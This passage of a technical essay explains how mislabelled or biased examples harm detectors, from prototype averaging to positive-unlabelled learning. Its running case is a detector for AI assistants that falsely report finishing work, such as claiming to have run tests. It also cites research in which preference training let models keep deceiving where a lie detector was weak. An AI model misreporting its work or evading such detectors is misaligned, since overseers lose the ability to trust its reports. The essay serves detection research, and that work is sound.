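A four-layer network was small even in 2022, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems, but the size of the drop may carry over better. In an earlier study with a larger network, Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2020), in *RNNP*, got 80.5% accuracy from five correct pictures per class. Accuracy fell by 5 points with one wrong picture and by 16 with two, almost the same as in Liang and colleagues' tests. Better features raised accuracy with correct pictures but didn't give much protection against wrong ones. Liang and colleagues also found a way of training their feature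 network that raised accuracy by about a point with clean labels but lowered it by about four points with two wrong pictures.

### Errors that point the same way

The wrong pictures in the table came from a random mixture of the other classes. Liang and colleagues also tried taking both wrong pictures in each class from the same other class, using fixed pairings. This lowered accuracy further, from 51.4% to 47.8%. When the two wrong pictures came from classes outside the test, accuracy was 57.1%.

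A simplified calculation gives the same order. It assumes that the centres of all the classes are equally far apart, with a squared distance of 2 between any two, and that a new picture lies exactly at the centre of the dogs. If all the examples are correct, the picture's squared distance is 0 from the dog prototype and 2 from every other prototype, a safety margin of 2.

- If two of the five examples in each class are strays, every prototype drifts off in some unrelated direction, and the margin falls to 1.2.
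- If the wrong examples come from a mixture of the other classes, the cat prototype may include one dog. This pulls it towards the new picture and cuts the margin to 0.8.
- If both of the wrong cats are dogs, the two errors add up, and the margin is only 0.4.

A yes-or-no detector has only two classes, so every honest reply that the team mistakes for a false claim pulls the positive prototype towards the honest one. The errors may also share a more specific direction. If users flag replies because they are disappointed, many of the wrong examples will resemble transcript 3, the true but disappointing report, and the detector will then partly respond to disappointing replies. Occasional accidental flags do less harm because they have less in common.

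### Discounting the odd one out

A team usually can't just delete the wrong examples, because it doesn't know which ones they are. Liang and colleagues therefore tested ways of building a prototype that is less sensitive to examples that do not fit.

The simplest alternative to the average is the *median*. In several dimensions, the median is the point with the smallest total distance to the examples. The average minimizes the total *squared* distance, so distant examples influence it more.

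*Similarity weighting* starts by measuring how similar each example is, on average, to the others with the same label. If this score is $a_i$ for example $i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}.$$

The setting $T$ controls how strongly the weighting favors typical examples. A very large $T$ gives the ordinary average, and a $T$ close to 0 keeps only the most typical example.

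The most elaborate remedy, TraNFS, is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It compares all the examples in a task with one another and produces the prototypes itself. The researchers deliberately mislabelled some pictures during training and taught the network to sort new pictures correctly, put each prototype near the average of the correct examples, and pick out the mislabelled ones.

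The table compares the remedies when there are five pictures per class.

| Method | One wrong | Two wrong, mixed classes | Two wrong, same class | Two strays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 62.4% | 51.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% |
| Median | 63.2% | 51.9% | 48.8% | 57.9% |
| Similarity weighting (cosine) | 63.5% | 52.4% | 49.4% | 58.4% |
| TraNFS (three layers) | 65.1% | 56.7% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
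| Wrong ones removed | 66.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |

The median hardly helps. It works like an average in which each example's weight is one divided by its distance from the centre. In a space with many dimensions, the examples may all be about equally far from the centre. If so, their weights are almost equal and the median is close to the ordinary average.

A harsher setting can make similarity weighting somewhat more accurate when some labels are wrong, but it lowers accuracy when they are all right. One version reached 53.8% accuracy with two wrong pictures from mixed classes and lost less than a percentage point when all the labels were right. An even harsher setting threw away so many good examples that accuracy with perfect labels fell from 68% to 57%. To choose the right setting, a developer would need to know roughly how many examples are wrong.

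When two of the pictures are misleading and come from mixed classes, TraNFS recovers almost half of the lost accuracy. It owes this to seeing wrong labels during training, since a version trained only on correct labels reached 52.9%, little better than similarity weighting. Its training also required thousands of reliably labelled pictures from other classes. The team with ten transcripts would need something comparable, such as a large set of other detection tasks with trustworthy labels.

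Removing the wrong pictures worked better than every automatic remedy in these tests, even though it left fewer examples. This comparison is useful here because a person with the logs can check all ten transcripts, which would be impractical with a million pictures.

Mazumder and colleagues' method, RNNP, tries to move wrong examples back to the correct group. It creates extra points by mixing pairs of examples that have the same label, in proportions of 80 to 20. Then it regroups all the points around the prototypes, recalculates the prototypes, and repeats this three times. A cat labeled "dog" should lie nearer to the other cats, so the regrouping should gradually return it to them. In their tests with two wrong pictures out of five, RNNP raised accuracy from 64.6% to 69.0%. When Liang and colleagues reproduced the method, it gained only 0.2 points.

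The difference may come from the features. Regrouping works only if a mislabelled cat's features are closer to those of the other cats, and Mazumder and colleagues' network separated the classes much better. Their method also has no group for strays, which belong to none of the classes. It did no better than ordinary averaging when Liang and colleagues tested it with strays.

When there are only a few examples, methods designed to handle wrong labels in large datasets can do worse than no correction at all. Mazumder and colleagues tested Co-Teaching+ and JoCoR, which train a pair of networks together to limit the influence of wrong labels. With two wrong pictures out of five, the methods reached about 59% and 60% accuracy, while the same few-shot system got 65% without correction. Both methods retrain the networks on the examples, and 25 pictures are far too few for that.

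The problem persists in more recent work on pictures, and weighting still brings moderate gains. In *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (2025), Zhang, Song and colleagues adapted a trained network using ten examples per class, and its accuracy dropped steeply as the share of strays grew. They then gave more weight to pictures, and to regions within pictures, that fitted the rest of the task. This improved six existing methods by 2.7 to 6.6 points on a benchmark with added strays.

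All of these remedies need the correct examples to form the largest consistent group. Liang and colleagues state this assumption and excluded conditions that would break it. Even when three out of five pictures were wrong, the correct class had more pictures than any single wrong class.

A method that discounts unusual examples can't distinguish a wrong example from a correct example of a rare kind, and a small set may contain only one of each. Such a method could easily fail on the ten transcripts. Seven of them concern software tests, so if the team had one correct example of an assistant that skipped part of a document review, that example would look unusual, and every remedy that favours typical examples would reduce its influence. Nine of the replies also share tick marks, which would seem to confirm that those nine belong together.

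### Small and noisy example sets for language models

Larger pretrained models reduce the damage but do not remove it. Much of the recent work on wrong labels in small sets uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Developers often adapt CLIP by *prompt tuning*, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts a short sequence of numbers that it takes as input along with the class names. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes prompt tuning as fairly robust to wrong labels, but says accuracy falls severely when they become very common. *TecoPrompt* (2026) states, as Liang and colleagues do, that errors are generally harder to handle when all the mislabeled examples of a class have the same wrong label.

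The closest test of averaging inside a language model concerns *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour instead of detecting it. Researchers average the model's activations over responses that show some behaviour, then subtract the average over responses that do not. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes makes the behaviour more likely. A prototype detector would compare the same two averages.

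In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted the examples used to steer six behaviours, including power-seeking and a wish to survive, in three small open models. Steering mostly still worked when 10% to 20% of the examples were corrupted. But they used 800 pairs of responses, so chance mattered much less than it would with ten transcripts.

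When they swapped the labels within some pairs, the vector became shorter but kept roughly its direction. This fits the worked example, in which errors on both sides moved the prototypes closer together and left the threshold at 0. When they replaced some pairs with examples of a different behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour, and steering often began to produce it. These consistent errors did the most damage, and in a further test, using about ten times as much data did not make them harmless.

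They also replaced the ordinary average with *robust* averages, which are designed to tolerate some bad data. The most successful, by Lee and Valiant, roughly estimates the centre and gives less weight to the points farthest from it. It undid much of the damage from random text and swapped labels. Most of the others gave almost the same result as the ordinary average, and some detected no outliers to remove.

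Anderson and Phillips explain why robust averaging methods struggle. A single extreme point can move an average any distance, but it is easy to spot. A tight cluster of wrong points at an ordinary distance from the centre is much harder to spot, because no single point looks unusual. The mathematical guarantees for robust averages usually require many more examples than features, but a probe may have only ten transcripts as examples, with 4,096 features each. With some adjustments, several methods still did well on small artificial datasets, but these results depended on the correct points following a regular bell-shaped pattern.

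A robust average can be worse than an ordinary one. In one of Anderson and colleagues' tests, a set of wealth-seeking examples also contained some examples of power-seeking, which has similar activations. The Lee–Valiant method treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as the outliers, and its vector ended up closer to power-seeking than the ordinary average was. The equivalent for the ten transcripts would be a mixture of false claims and merely overconfident ones.

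The evidence is more encouraging for small sets with correct labels. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used one to ten positive examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. One of their probes compares a new text with the average of each class, much as the prototype method does. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. The benefit nearly vanished with 50 or more positives.

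The worked example suggests that extra negatives help because they fix the position of the negative prototype, which reduces the standard deviation of the threshold from 0.32 to 0.22. But a wrong positive example still moves the threshold by 0.2. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test wrong labels, and for the spam task they kept only emails that the language model classified correctly, which would have removed many mislabelled ones before training.

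In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested wrong labels on 113 text classification tasks to see whether sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler and more interpretable features, would make probes more robust. On average, these features gave no advantage over an ordinary linear probe, either with as few as two training examples or with up to half of the labels flipped. The researchers varied the number of examples and the share of wrong labels separately, so their results do not show what one wrong label does to a probe trained on five examples.

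Kantamneni and colleagues also ran into a problem that any team with doubtful labels will face. Developers usually choose between methods by testing them on labelled examples they have held back, but those labels may be wrong too. A team that held back two of its ten transcripts, for example, could find that one of them was transcript 3. The comparison may then favour the method that best reproduces the errors. For the tests with flipped labels, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore fixed their methods in advance.

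## When do errors in the examples average out, and when do they persist?

Collecting more examples helps when their errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel, but it does not help with an error that all the examples share. Experiments on combining police composites show both effects.

In *Four heads are better than one*, Bruce, Ness and colleagues (2002) had four people make composites of the same face with PRO-fit, either from memory or with a picture to refer to, and then blended the four composites into one. Raters judged the blend a better likeness than the individual composites were on average, and as good as the best of them. This would help the police, who can't tell which of four witnesses has made the best composite. In a second experiment, people who did not know the targets tried to pick them out of lineups, and the blends led to the most correct choices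 and the fewest false ones. People who knew the targets tended to recognise them better from several composites than from one, whether they saw a blend or the separate pictures together.

Suppose that every witness gets the width of the nose wrong. Part of the error, $s$, is the same for all of them, and the rest varies independently from witness to witness with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If $n$ witnesses' composites are averaged, the expected squared error is

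$$s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With four witnesses, the second term falls to a quarter and the first does not change. The witnesses would share an error if they had all seen the man from the same side or in the same bad light, if they had talked about him afterwards, or if the software had no nose like his. A single witness who makes four composites will probably repeat many mistakes. Valentine and others found in 2010 that people correctly named 24% of individual composites, 32% of blends of four composites by one witness, and 44% of blends of composites by four witnesses.

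Wrong labels, or *label noise*, can cancel out or persist for the same reasons. The outcome depends on whether the chance of a wrong label is the same for every example, differs between classes, or varies from example to example.

### Labels that flip at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the simplest model, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. They illustrate it with a new customs official learning to recognise smugglers. For a while, officials search every traveller thoroughly, and then the new official forms a rule based on what smugglers look like. Some searches miss a smuggler's stash, and some catch an innocent person whose luggage contains something somebody else hid.

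Let $p$ be the true probability that a case with certain features belongs to the target, and let $r$ be the chance that its label is wrong. The case can get a positive label in two ways: it belongs to the target and the label is right, or it does not belong and the label is wrong. The probability of a positive label is therefore

$$\tilde p = (1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p) = (1-2r)\,p + r.$$

If $r$ is 0.3, then $\tilde p = 0.4p + 0.3$. A case that certainly belongs to the target gets a positive label 70% of the time, and one that certainly does not belong gets one 30% of the time. $\tilde p$ is always on the same side of 0.5 as $p$, and equals 0.5 when $p$ does. So a detector that learns $\tilde p$ perfectly and flags everything above 0.5 will make the same decisions as one that learned from perfect labels.

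It will need more examples to get there, though. A rule that is wrong about a share $d$ of travellers will disagree with a share $r + d(1-2r)$ of the labels. With perfect labels, a rule that is wrong about 20% of travellers disagrees with 20% of the labels, and the correct rule disagrees with none. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the bad rule disagrees with 38% and the correct rule with 30%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8.

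Chance variation in a measured percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. To measure a gap 0.4 times as wide with the same reliability, the official therefore needs about $1/0.4^2$, or 6.25, times as many examples. The general factor is $1/(1-2r)^2$.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Examples needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
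| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 50% | no number is enough |

These factors are approximate. A single contradiction can eliminate a rule only when the labels are perfect, so with any noise the official must instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird prove that this is enough, but also that finding such a rule can be computationally intractable.

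In the earlier worked example, the gap between the prototypes shrank by the same factor, $1-2r$, when a fifth of the labels on each side were wrong.

The result concerns the best rule a learner could find, but some common training methods do not find that rule. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that a broad family of boosting methods, which combine many weak rules into a strong one, is inherently ill-suited to random label noise. The model also assumes that only the label can be wrong. Angluin and Laird point out that it doesn't cover a noisy transmission line that garbles the example itself. It therefore doesn't apply to a transcript that somebody has retyped from memory.

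Errors chosen by an adversary can do much more harm than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of problems, no learner can reliably get its error rate below the share of examples that an adversary chooses and labels to do the most damage. A developer who wanted a detector with a 5% error rate could not count on getting one if an adversary controlled 5% of the examples.

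One clue to how noisy the labels are in real safety data is how often raters agree. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a large dataset of questions and chatbot answers, in which an average of 3.34 raters judged each question-answer pair. They agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

Suppose these figures are the chance that two raters agree, and each rater errs independently at rate $r$. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is $(1-r)^2 + r^2$. This would make the error rate about 10% for the safety labels and 27% for the comparisons. A developer would need about 1.6 times as many safety labels, or 4.6 times as many comparisons, as with perfect raters. More data would probably help less than these estimates imply, because raters find some cases much harder than others and so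 don't err at one constant rate. Raters who all misunderstand the instructions in the same way will also agree perfectly, so the agreement rate won't reveal their errors.

### Labels that miss more of one class

Labels based on user complaints are not flipped at random. Suppose the team with the ten transcripts eventually collects thousands of replies, and labels a reply a false claim if a user flagged it and honest if nobody did. Users rarely flag an honest reply, but they overlook many false claims.

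Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed noise of this kind, in which the error rate depends on the true class but on nothing else about the case. Let $a$ be the share of true violations labelled harmless, and $b$ the share of harmless cases labelled as violations. The probability of a positive label is now

$$\tilde p = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p) = (1-a-b)\,p + b.$$

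*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same relationship for the class probabilities that a classifier estimates from noisy labels. Setting $\tilde p$ to one half shows where a detector with the usual threshold will really draw the line:

$$p = \frac{\tfrac12 - b}{1-a-b}.$$

If users overlook 40% of false claims and never flag an honest reply, the detector catches only replies that are at least 83% likely to be false claims ($0.5/0.6$). A reply with a 70% chance of being a false claim has only a 42% chance of being flagged by users, which is below the detector's 50% cutoff, so the detector lets it pass. More data from the same users will not change this.

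The detector still ranks the replies correctly, because $\tilde p$ rises whenever $p$ does. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies this theory to gamma-ray astronomy, explains that the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. With enough data, the detector's AUROC on a carefully labelled test set would therefore be as high as if it had been trained on perfect labels.

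If the team knows the two error rates, it can correct the threshold. Natarajan and colleagues show that the right place to cut the noisy score is

$$\frac{1-a+b}{2},$$

which is 0.3 in this example. A reply with an even chance of being a false claim has a 30% chance of carrying a flag, so the corrected detector starts flagging exactly where it should.

The team can also build the correction into training. Training adjusts a detector to reduce its *loss*, a penalty for scores that do not fit the labels. Let $\ell_+$ be the penalty that a score would get if the reply were a false claim, and $\ell_-$ the penalty if it were honest. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary penalty with

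$$\frac{(1-b)\,\ell_+ - a\,\ell_-}{1-a-b} \;\text{ for flagged replies}, \qquad \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_- - b\,\ell_+}{1-a-b} \;\text{ for the rest}.$$

In the example, an unflagged reply gets the ordinary penalty $\ell_-$, and a flagged reply gets $1.67\,\ell_+ - 0.67\,\ell_-$. Users overlook two false claims for every three they flag, and the team wrongly treats those two as honest. Multiplying $\ell_+$ by 1.67 makes the three flagged replies count as five, and subtracting $0.67\,\ell_-$ for each of them cancels the two $\ell_-$ penalties wrongly given to the overlooked replies. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss with perfect labels.

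With corrections of this kind, Natarajan and colleagues got over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset in which 40% of the labels were wrong. The corrections become less reliable as $a + b$ approaches 1, because dividing by a very small number magnifies chance variation in the data.

A more basic problem is that developers seldom know the error rates. Suppose users flag 30% of replies of a certain kind as false. Perhaps 30% are false and users noticed every one, or perhaps 50% are false and users missed 40% of those. Both explanations predict the same data. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that this ambiguity affects most classification problems with noisy labels, so even unlimited data would not reveal the best decision rule. One exception is a problem with two equally common classes.

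Angluin and Laird show that the customs official can work out the error rate from the noisy labels alone, assuming also that the error rate is the same for both classes and that some rule separates smugglers from other travellers perfectly. Any label that disagrees with that rule must be an error, so the smallest disagreement rate that any rule achieves is an estimate of $r$. But real detectors face borderline cases, where a mixture of labels may be correct.

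Natarajan and colleagues suggest choosing the correction by testing different values on held-out data. But held-out labels from the same users would contain the same oversights, so the team needs at least a small sample of replies that someone has checked against the logs.

### Labels that are wrong about particular cases

Correcting the threshold works only if users are equally likely to overlook every false claim. In practice, the chance that a label is wrong often depends on the case itself. The formula stays the same, but $a$ and $b$ now vary with the case's features $x$:

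$$\tilde p(x) = \big(1-a(x)-b(x)\big)\,p(x) + b(x).$$

The noise can now change the order of the cases. A case that is certainly a violation but that users overlook 90% of the time gets a score of 0.1. An ambiguous case with $p = 0.5$ that users always judge correctly gets a score of 0.5. Any threshold low enough to flag the first case also flags the second.

Angluin and Laird give an example in which this leads a learner to the wrong rule. Every case belongs to the target. One case in ten is type A, and people mislabel 60% of these. The rest are type B, and people mislabel 48% of them. The correct rule, "everything belongs", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The wrong rule, "only type B belongs", disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that looks for the rule with the fewest disagreements will eventually choose the wrong one, although fewer than half the labels are wrong.

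More data makes the learner more likely to settle on the wrong answer for type A. If it goes by the majority of the labels, it will be right by luck 32% of the time with five labels, about 2% of the time with 101, and almost never with 1,001. A standard confidence interval would narrow as the data grew, but it would be centred on the wrong value.

The overall error rate therefore says little about how much harm the errors will do. Imagine 1,000 false claims, 900 about software tests and 100 about document reviews. People label all 900 correctly but mistake 90 of the 100 document reviews for honest replies. Only 9% of the labels are wrong, yet a detector will learn that false claims about document reviews are honest. If 40% of all labels were wrong at random, a detector could still learn the right boundary, given 25 times as much data. (The chance that users flag a given kind of violation,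 its *flagging rate*, often varies in this way.)

In principle, a developer can correct for errors that depend on the case. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss to these errors, but the correction then requires an error rate for each case instead of two overall rates. A developer who knew those rates would already know a great deal about the true labels.

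### Networks that memorise their labels

All these calculations assume that the learner pools similar cases, so that the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. A large neural network doesn't have to do this, because it may have enough capacity to memorise every label separately. In an experiment published in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and others trained standard image networks on photographs with completely random labels. The networks learned to reproduce nearly all the labels, although there was no pattern to find.

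This made label noise look like a serious threat to deep learning. According to Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), most defences at the time either modified the network's architecture or tried to estimate the true labels. They looked instead for loss functions that tolerate noise without doing either, and found that one based on the absolute size of the error does. The usual loss for classifiers has no upper limit, so a network that confidently contradicts a wrong label receives a very large penalty, which pushes it strongly towards memorising that label. The absolute error has a maximum, which limits the influence of any single wrong label.

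Later in 2017, however, Arpit and others found that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. Developers can therefore limit memorisation by stopping training early, or by ignoring examples whose labels the network still predicts poorly. Co-Teaching+, which did badly with 25 pictures in Mazumder and colleagues' tests, is one of a family of methods based on this idea.

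These defences are designed for scattered errors. If people consistently label false claims about document reviews as honest, the network can learn this as a simple pattern, just as it learns correct patterns. It will probably do so early in training, so the wrong labels will not look surprising.

### Labels that answered a different question

Errors can be systematic even when every rater did the job properly. *Preference data* consists of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a rater preferred. Developers use it to train language models to give better or safer answers. The raters may only have compared the two replies, so using the preferred replies as examples of safe behaviour and the rejected ones as examples of unsafe behaviour can mislabel both.

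Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, wanted pairs of replies in which the preferred one was safe and the rejected one was not. They took 92,840 pairs from two widely used datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini judge the safety of each reply separately. It judged 82.2% of the preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF to be unsafe, and 87.2% of the rejected replies in HH-RLHF to be safe. Only 10,931 pairs (11.8%) had a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one.

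Kumar and colleagues' totals imply that pairs with reversed labels are rare, though they do find some. In one example from HH-RLHF, a user asks for a senator's home address. The preferred reply is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal.

| Verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply safe, rejected reply unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
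| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Preferred reply unsafe, rejected reply safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, raters chose the safer of two replies, and usually both were unsafe. Their labels could all be correct about which reply was safer, and would be wrong only if a developer took them to mean that the chosen reply was safe.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF in two portions. For the helpful portion, people asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the harmless portion, they tried to provoke harmful replies and were asked only which of the two was more harmful. Kumar and colleagues write that a rejected reply in HH-RLHF is one that was less helpful, not less safe, but this is true only of the helpful portion. The subset they used contains 49,388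 pairs, while the whole harmless portion has about 42,000 preferred replies, so the subset must include thousands of pairs from the helpful portion. That portion covers topics such as cooking and holidays, where both replies are likely to be safe.

The harmless portion has the same problem as PKU-SafeRLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of its preferred replies and judged 43.7% harmful. Raters had chosen these only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of punctuation. The remaining 11.8% were suitable replies for a safe assistant, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. A model trained to imitate the preferred replies could learn to respond to dangerous requests with failures such as repetition or strings of punctuation.

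Suppose a developer trained a detector on PKU-SafeRLHF, using the preferred replies as harmless examples and the rejected ones as violations. Judging by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, about 46% of the true violations would be labeled harmless, and about 11% of the harmless replies would be labeled violations. If these error rates depended only on whether a reply was truly a violation, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag a reply only when it was at least 90% likely to be one.

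The errors depend on how severe the violation is. When both replies in a pair are unsafe, the milder one gets the "harmless" label, so mild violations are mislabelled much more often than severe ones. The detector would tend to learn to distinguish mild violations from severe ones instead of harmless replies from violations. Ten times as many pairs would only locate the boundary between mild and severe violations more precisely.

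Pairs of unsafe replies may still be useful for training a chatbot, because one reply is worse than the other. But they can't show the chatbot what a safe reply would look like.

It is hard to tell how much the cleaning helped, because Kumar and colleagues did not train any models on the original pairs. In their closest comparison, they repeated the experiment with pairs built from BeaverTails, matching replies labelled safe with replies to the same prompt labelled unsafe. This gave 45,175 pairs, about four times as many as the cleaned set, but the results were worse. After standard training on the cleaned set, their version of LLaMA-3-8B favoured the right reply in 88.9% of test pairs, and 22% of its answers to prompts from three separate safety tests were harmful. After training on the BeaverTails pairs, the figures were 63.2% and 72%.

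Kumar and colleagues take the lower accuracy as a sign that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. That is plausible, and it would mean that a small clean dataset beat a large noisy one. But the datasets also differ in other ways. The BeaverTails pairs come from only 4,617 prompts, with about ten pairs each, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The experiment also used only one training run per combination of model and method.

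BeaverTails may have a mismatch of its own. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety classifier LlamaGuard 4 agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample from PKU-SafeRLHF but only 50% in a sample from BeaverTails. This may be partly because BeaverTails raters judged the question and answer together. A sensible answer to an alarming question can then be labelled "unsafe", which is wrong for a detector meant to judge the answer.

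GPT-4o-mini, the judge that cleaned the data, also makes mistakes. Kumar and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 200 replies from their safety tests, and the two agreed on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini called a reply safe that people considered unsafe. If it was equally lenient with the preference data, the true share of unsafe preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF is higher than 82.2%, and some of the "safe" replies in the cleaned set are unsafe. Filtering with a lenient judge removes many errors, but the remaining ones don't average out because they are all in the same direction.

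Other automatic audits look for labels that differ from those of similar texts. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared each text's label with the labels of the most similar texts in 11 safety datasets. It flagged an average of 6.2% of labels as errors, including 7.0% in BeaverTails and 15.1% in the harmless portion of Anthropic's data, though people did not check all of these. The method assumes that similar texts have the same true label. It works well for isolated slips, such as an "unsafe" label on a reply that says one cannot legally hack Amazon. But if raters have mislabelled a whole group of similar texts, each wrong label will match its neighbours and appear correct. This may partly explain why the 15.1% is so much lower than the 43.7% of preferred replies that Chehbouni and colleagues judged harmful, although the two audits did not measure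 quite the same thing.

Systematic errors become more serious when a model can adapt to them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied preference training in which an imperfect lie detector helped produce the labels. Simulated raters rejected most lies the detector caught but tended to prefer the ones it missed, so the labels were wrong mainly where the detector was weak. Some models became honest, and others kept deceiving in ways the detector missed. Honesty was more likely when the detector missed few lies, when the training method gave the model little room to explore new kinds of answers, and when training kept the model close to a trusted original. Random mistakes by the raters would have given the models much less to exploit, because they would not have reliably rewarded any particular kind of lie.

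## What does a detector learn when only the obvious cases were flagged?

Sets of flagged outputs are usually biased, because people and filters can flag only the violations they recognise. Users notice false claims about running tests much more often than false claims about reading documents, so a team that treats every unflagged reply as harmless will include most of the false claims about reading documents in its harmless examples.

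*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four filters used to clean language models' training text with three newer safety classifiers. The filters missed the categories that the classifiers flagged most, such as privacy, intellectual property and political content. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences in the representation and toxicity category.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) includes a test sentence saying that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The sentence contains no slur or profanity, and the language model OLMo-2-7B did not flag it, though two other models did. OLMo-2-7B raises few false alarms, so a developer who used it to collect a seed set would get mostly genuine violations but few like this one.

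Users sometimes like the behaviour that a developer wants to detect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations that might disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. A team that looked for violations among the thumbs-down ratings would find too few of these conversations.

### The flagging rate

Learning from flags is a case of *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which some positive cases are labelled and any other case could be positive or negative. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. People often assume that every unlabelled case is negative because standard training methods then work without changes. Bekker and Davis call this the "most naive" assumption.

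Suppose that nobody flags a harmless case. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a case with features $x$ is a violation, and let $e(x)$ be the *flagging rate*, the probability that a true violation with those features gets a flag. Then

$$P(\text{flag} \mid x) = e(x)\,p(x).$$

This is the earlier formula for noisy labels with $b = 0$ and $e = 1 - a$.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, solved the problem for the case where every violation has the same probability, $c$, of being flagged. A developer can train a detector to predict flags, then divide its scores by $c$ to get the probability of a violation. To estimate $c$, the developer averages the detector's scores on flagged cases held back from training. If the features make it certain that these cases are violations, each had a probability $c$ of being flagged, so a good detector should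 give them an average score of about $c$. If some of the cases are borderline, the estimate will be too low.

Elkan and Noto first tried this on artificial data in which 20% of the positives had labels. They estimated that rate at 19.28% using only 20 labelled cases. They then trained a classifier to find records that belonged in a specialised protein database, using 2,453 known members and 4,906 records from a general database. They had identified by hand 348 general records that also belonged, but hid this from the classifier. A version of their method that counts each unlabelled record as partly positive and partly negative reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for training on the true labels. This was a fairly easy test, since about 88% of the positives had labels.

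A constant flagging rate also makes the flagged cases a fair sample of all violations, so a detector's recall on the flagged cases is a good estimate of its recall on all violations. But *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) says a constant rate is unlikely in many situations. Bekker and Davis point out that even in medicine, a sick person's chance of seeing a doctor depends on income and on how bad the symptoms are.

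### Sixty blunt violations and forty subtle ones

Suppose a month of traffic contains 100 false completion claims. Sixty are blunt, such as claims about tests the assistant never ran, and 40 are subtle, such as claims about documents it never opened. Reviewers flag 90% of the blunt ones and 10% of the subtle ones.

| | Violations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60 | 54 | 6 |
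| Subtle | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 42 |

The seed set is 93% blunt (54 of 58), although only 60% of the violations are. Every label in it is correct.

Suppose the team trains a detector on these flags and treats unflagged replies as harmless. For simplicity, assume the detector can distinguish blunt violations, subtle violations and honest replies. If it learns the flag probabilities perfectly, it scores blunt violations at 0.9 and subtle ones at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches every blunt violation and no subtle ones.

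When the team tests this detector on flagged cases, it finds 54 of 58, a recall of 93%, but its real recall is 60%. The detector also finds six blunt violations that the reviewers overlooked, which the test wrongly counts as false positives.

Elkan and Noto's correction doesn't help here, because it assumes that reviewers flag all violations at the same rate. The average score on flagged cases is $(54 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1)/58$, or about 0.84. The team would conclude that reviewers had flagged 84% of the violations and that there were about 69 in total, 31 too few. Dividing a subtle violation's score by 0.84 raises it only from 0.10 to 0.12. The same division gives blunt violations a "probability" of 1.07, which suggests that the rate is not constant. But in real data, a score slightly above 1 could easily be due to chance.

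### What a correction would need to know

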